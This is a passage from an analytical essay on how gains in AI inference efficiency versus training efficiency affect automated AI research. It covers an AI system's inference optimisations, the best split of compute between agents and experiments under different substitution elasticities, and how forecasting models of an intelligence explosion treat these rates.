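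Sol also worked on the small draft model it uses for speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then launched the training and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. Sol also helped spread requests evenly across chips and find the best settings for different workloads, though OpenAI gives no figures for either. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb for those settings because there were too many combinations to test.

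If the two measured gains multiply, the same chips can generate about 44% more tokens (1.25 × 1.15). At 3.2-fold a year, ordinary progress would take just under four months to produce the same gain. OpenAI doesn't say how long Sol's work took or what its engineers would have achieved without it, so the figures don't show how much Sol has sped up progress in inference.

OpenAI's account has no comparable figures for training. Some of the kernel work might carry over, since training also runs the model forwards on each batch of text. But training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward step. Even if the full 20% saving applied to the forward step, it would cut the cost of a pretraining step by only about 7%.

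Published results on using AI to improve training come mostly from small models, as in Karpathy's autoresearch and METR's NanoGPT runs. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the past year, which suggests that AI is helping with training too, but the finding doesn't separate that help from other causes. So the evidence that AI improves inference first is only suggestive, and some of inference's apparent lead may reflect what companies choose to publish.

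### When inference alone gets ten times cheaper

The lab with 100,000 H100e for research uses 20,000 of them to run agents. We assume that this was the best split, that doubling both inputs doubles research, and that inference for the agents then drops to a tenth of the compute it used to need, while experiments need as much as before.

The lab could keep the same agents on 2,000 chips and give the other 18,000 to experiments, which would raise E by 22.5%. It could also leave the split alone and run ten times as many agents, or find the new best split with the formula for complements and substitutes, in which K/E changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1).

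| σ | Research with the same agents and more experiments | Research with the same split and ten times the agents | Research at the new best split | New best inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 7% |
| 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.05 | 2.80 | 71% |

Giving the freed chips to experiments adds 17% or 18% whatever σ is, so a lab that doesn't know σ can count on at least that much. The value of having more agents is far less certain. At σ = 0.5, the best plan is to have 3.7 times as many agents and 16% more experiments, while at σ = 2 it is to have 36 times as many agents and cut experiments by almost two-thirds.

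None of these results is close to a tenfold increase in research. If experiments also became ten times cheaper, research would rise tenfold at any σ, and the split would stay at 20%. If only experiments became ten times cheaper, research would rise 4.9-fold at σ = 0.5 and 8.2-fold at σ = 2. Cheaper experiments increase research more than cheaper agents do here, mainly because the lab was already using four-fifths of its chips for experiments.

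### When experiments consist of inference

The example assumes that cheaper inference doesn't make experiments cheaper. That is roughly true of pretraining experiments but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at each problem and learns from them. In Athanor, evaluating models and generating samples took 39% of the available GPU hours. Generating text took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

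If a fraction f of experiment compute goes to inference, and that part also becomes ten times cheaper, the same chips can run

1/(1 − f + f/10)

times as many experiments.

| Share of experiment compute that is inference | Experiments on the same chips | Research at the best split, σ = 0.5 | Best inference share, σ = 0.5 | Research at the best split, σ = 2 | Best inference share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
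| 0% | 1 | 1.3 | 7% | 2.8 | 71% |
| 39% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9% | 3.2 | 62% |
| 87% | 4.6 | 5.3 | 15% | 5.7 | 35% |

The more inference there is in the experiments, the less σ matters. Research at σ = 2 is about twice what it is at σ = 0.5 when experiments use no inference, but the difference is less than a tenth when they are 87% inference. The best inference share also stays closer to the original 20%, since the costs of agents and experiments are falling at more similar rates.

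Whether a saving on running the agents also applies to the experiments depends on its source. Better kernels and scheduling can speed up any model with a similar structure, including one undergoing reinforcement learning. Distilling the agents into a smaller model doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments on the large one. Speculative decoding may help less during reinforcement learning, because the main model keeps changing and a draft model trained to imitate an earlier version may guess its output less accurately.

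Each of these experiments may also be getting larger. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that the rising cost of running frontier models on benchmarks may track the cost of reinforcement learning. If each attempt takes 3 times as many tokens as last year, a threefold gain in inference efficiency only lets a lab run the same number of experiments on the same compute.

The 87% is also a rough upper limit, because it covers one stage of one model and pretraining experiments contain little inference. Labs don't publish how they divide experiment compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Estimating how much a lab would gain from cheaper inference requires both that figure and K.

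### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli asks whether cheaper and more capable agents could make AI progress accelerate by itself while chips and staff stay fixed. The usual approach adds all research labour together, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

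The paper therefore gives technology, A, two separate effects:

share of research tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

AI work per chip on the other tasks = c × A^η

The elasticities μ and η measure capability and efficiency, respectively. When technology improves by 1%, the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ% and each chip does η% more work. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, assuming quality and cost are interchangeable within a task.

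Technology itself improves at the rate δ × R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research output, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns exceed one:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

In this paper, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily K and E can replace each other. Its value is 0.61, the same as in GATE.

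If only efficiency improves quickly, agents soon finish the tasks they can do, and research is held up until people finish the rest. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller of the returns to efficiency and capability.

Historical growth rates give values for both returns. AI work per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which leads to a capability return of 3.45.

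Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

That rate is a weighted average of estimates that measure different things. The 3.2-fold annual fall in inference costs gets half the weight. The other half is split equally among the 2024 estimate for pretraining, an estimate for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale, which is only about 9% a year. Using the inference figure alone would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. Using the unadjusted fall in prices, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, would raise it to between 1.9 and 2.7, but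 would also count cheaper chips and thinner margins as better software.

The model explicitly excludes experiment compute, which matters most when inference improves faster than training. Faster inference gains raise the efficiency return and make an explosion look more likely, even if the lab can't run more experiments than before.

Adding experiments as a complement to labour would create a third condition, that the supply of experiments also grows fast enough. Research inputs would then have to include experiment compute, which raises their growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15 on Tadepalli's upper estimate. The efficiency return drops to 0.8, and the new return depends on which training estimate is right:

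| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Return for experiments |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

This assumes that experiments at a fixed capability remain useful. If each experiment has to use a constant fraction of the physical compute in a frontier run, better training methods don't let a lab run more experiments, and the return is zero. A lab with a fixed number of chips may also be unable to reach the higher rates. Outside researchers estimated those rates from models released while training runs were growing, and some of the gains may appear only at larger scales.

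### Models that use a single rate

Most forecasts avoid these complications by using one efficiency rate for everything. Kwa's model for METR assumes that training and inference efficiency both improve fivefold a year as of January 2026. This does little harm in that model because agents are never the bottleneck and software gains don't reduce the compute that experiments need.

The difference between training and inference efficiency gains matters more in models that use data on training efficiency to predict the supply of agents. Tadepalli notes that Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the return to research relies on pretraining efficiency. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and inference efficiency only threefold, using the training rate to predict the supply of agents overstates the return by about 60%.

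Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take the opposite extreme from Tadepalli and make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress. Cheaper inference then has no effect on research. They acknowledge that this assumption also rules out a software-only explosion. They chose it partly for simplicity, and say the model holds only while compute is the main bottleneck.

A single rate also hides any change in the best split. For a lab that starts with a 20% inference share, three years of uneven progress would change it as follows:

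| Yearly gain for agents | Yearly gain for experiments | Best share, σ = 0.5 | Best share, σ = 0.87 | Best share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8% | 16% | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 41% | 25% | 3% |

The last two rows use published rates but move the split in opposite directions. At 0.87, the value in the AI Futures Model, the best share stays between 16% and 25%, so a lab could ignore the difference without losing much.

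The amount of research is much more sensitive than the split. If agents and experiments both became five times as efficient each year, the same chips could do 125 times as much research after three years. If agents improved that fast but experiments became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the chips could do about six times as much at σ = 0.87, even with the best split.
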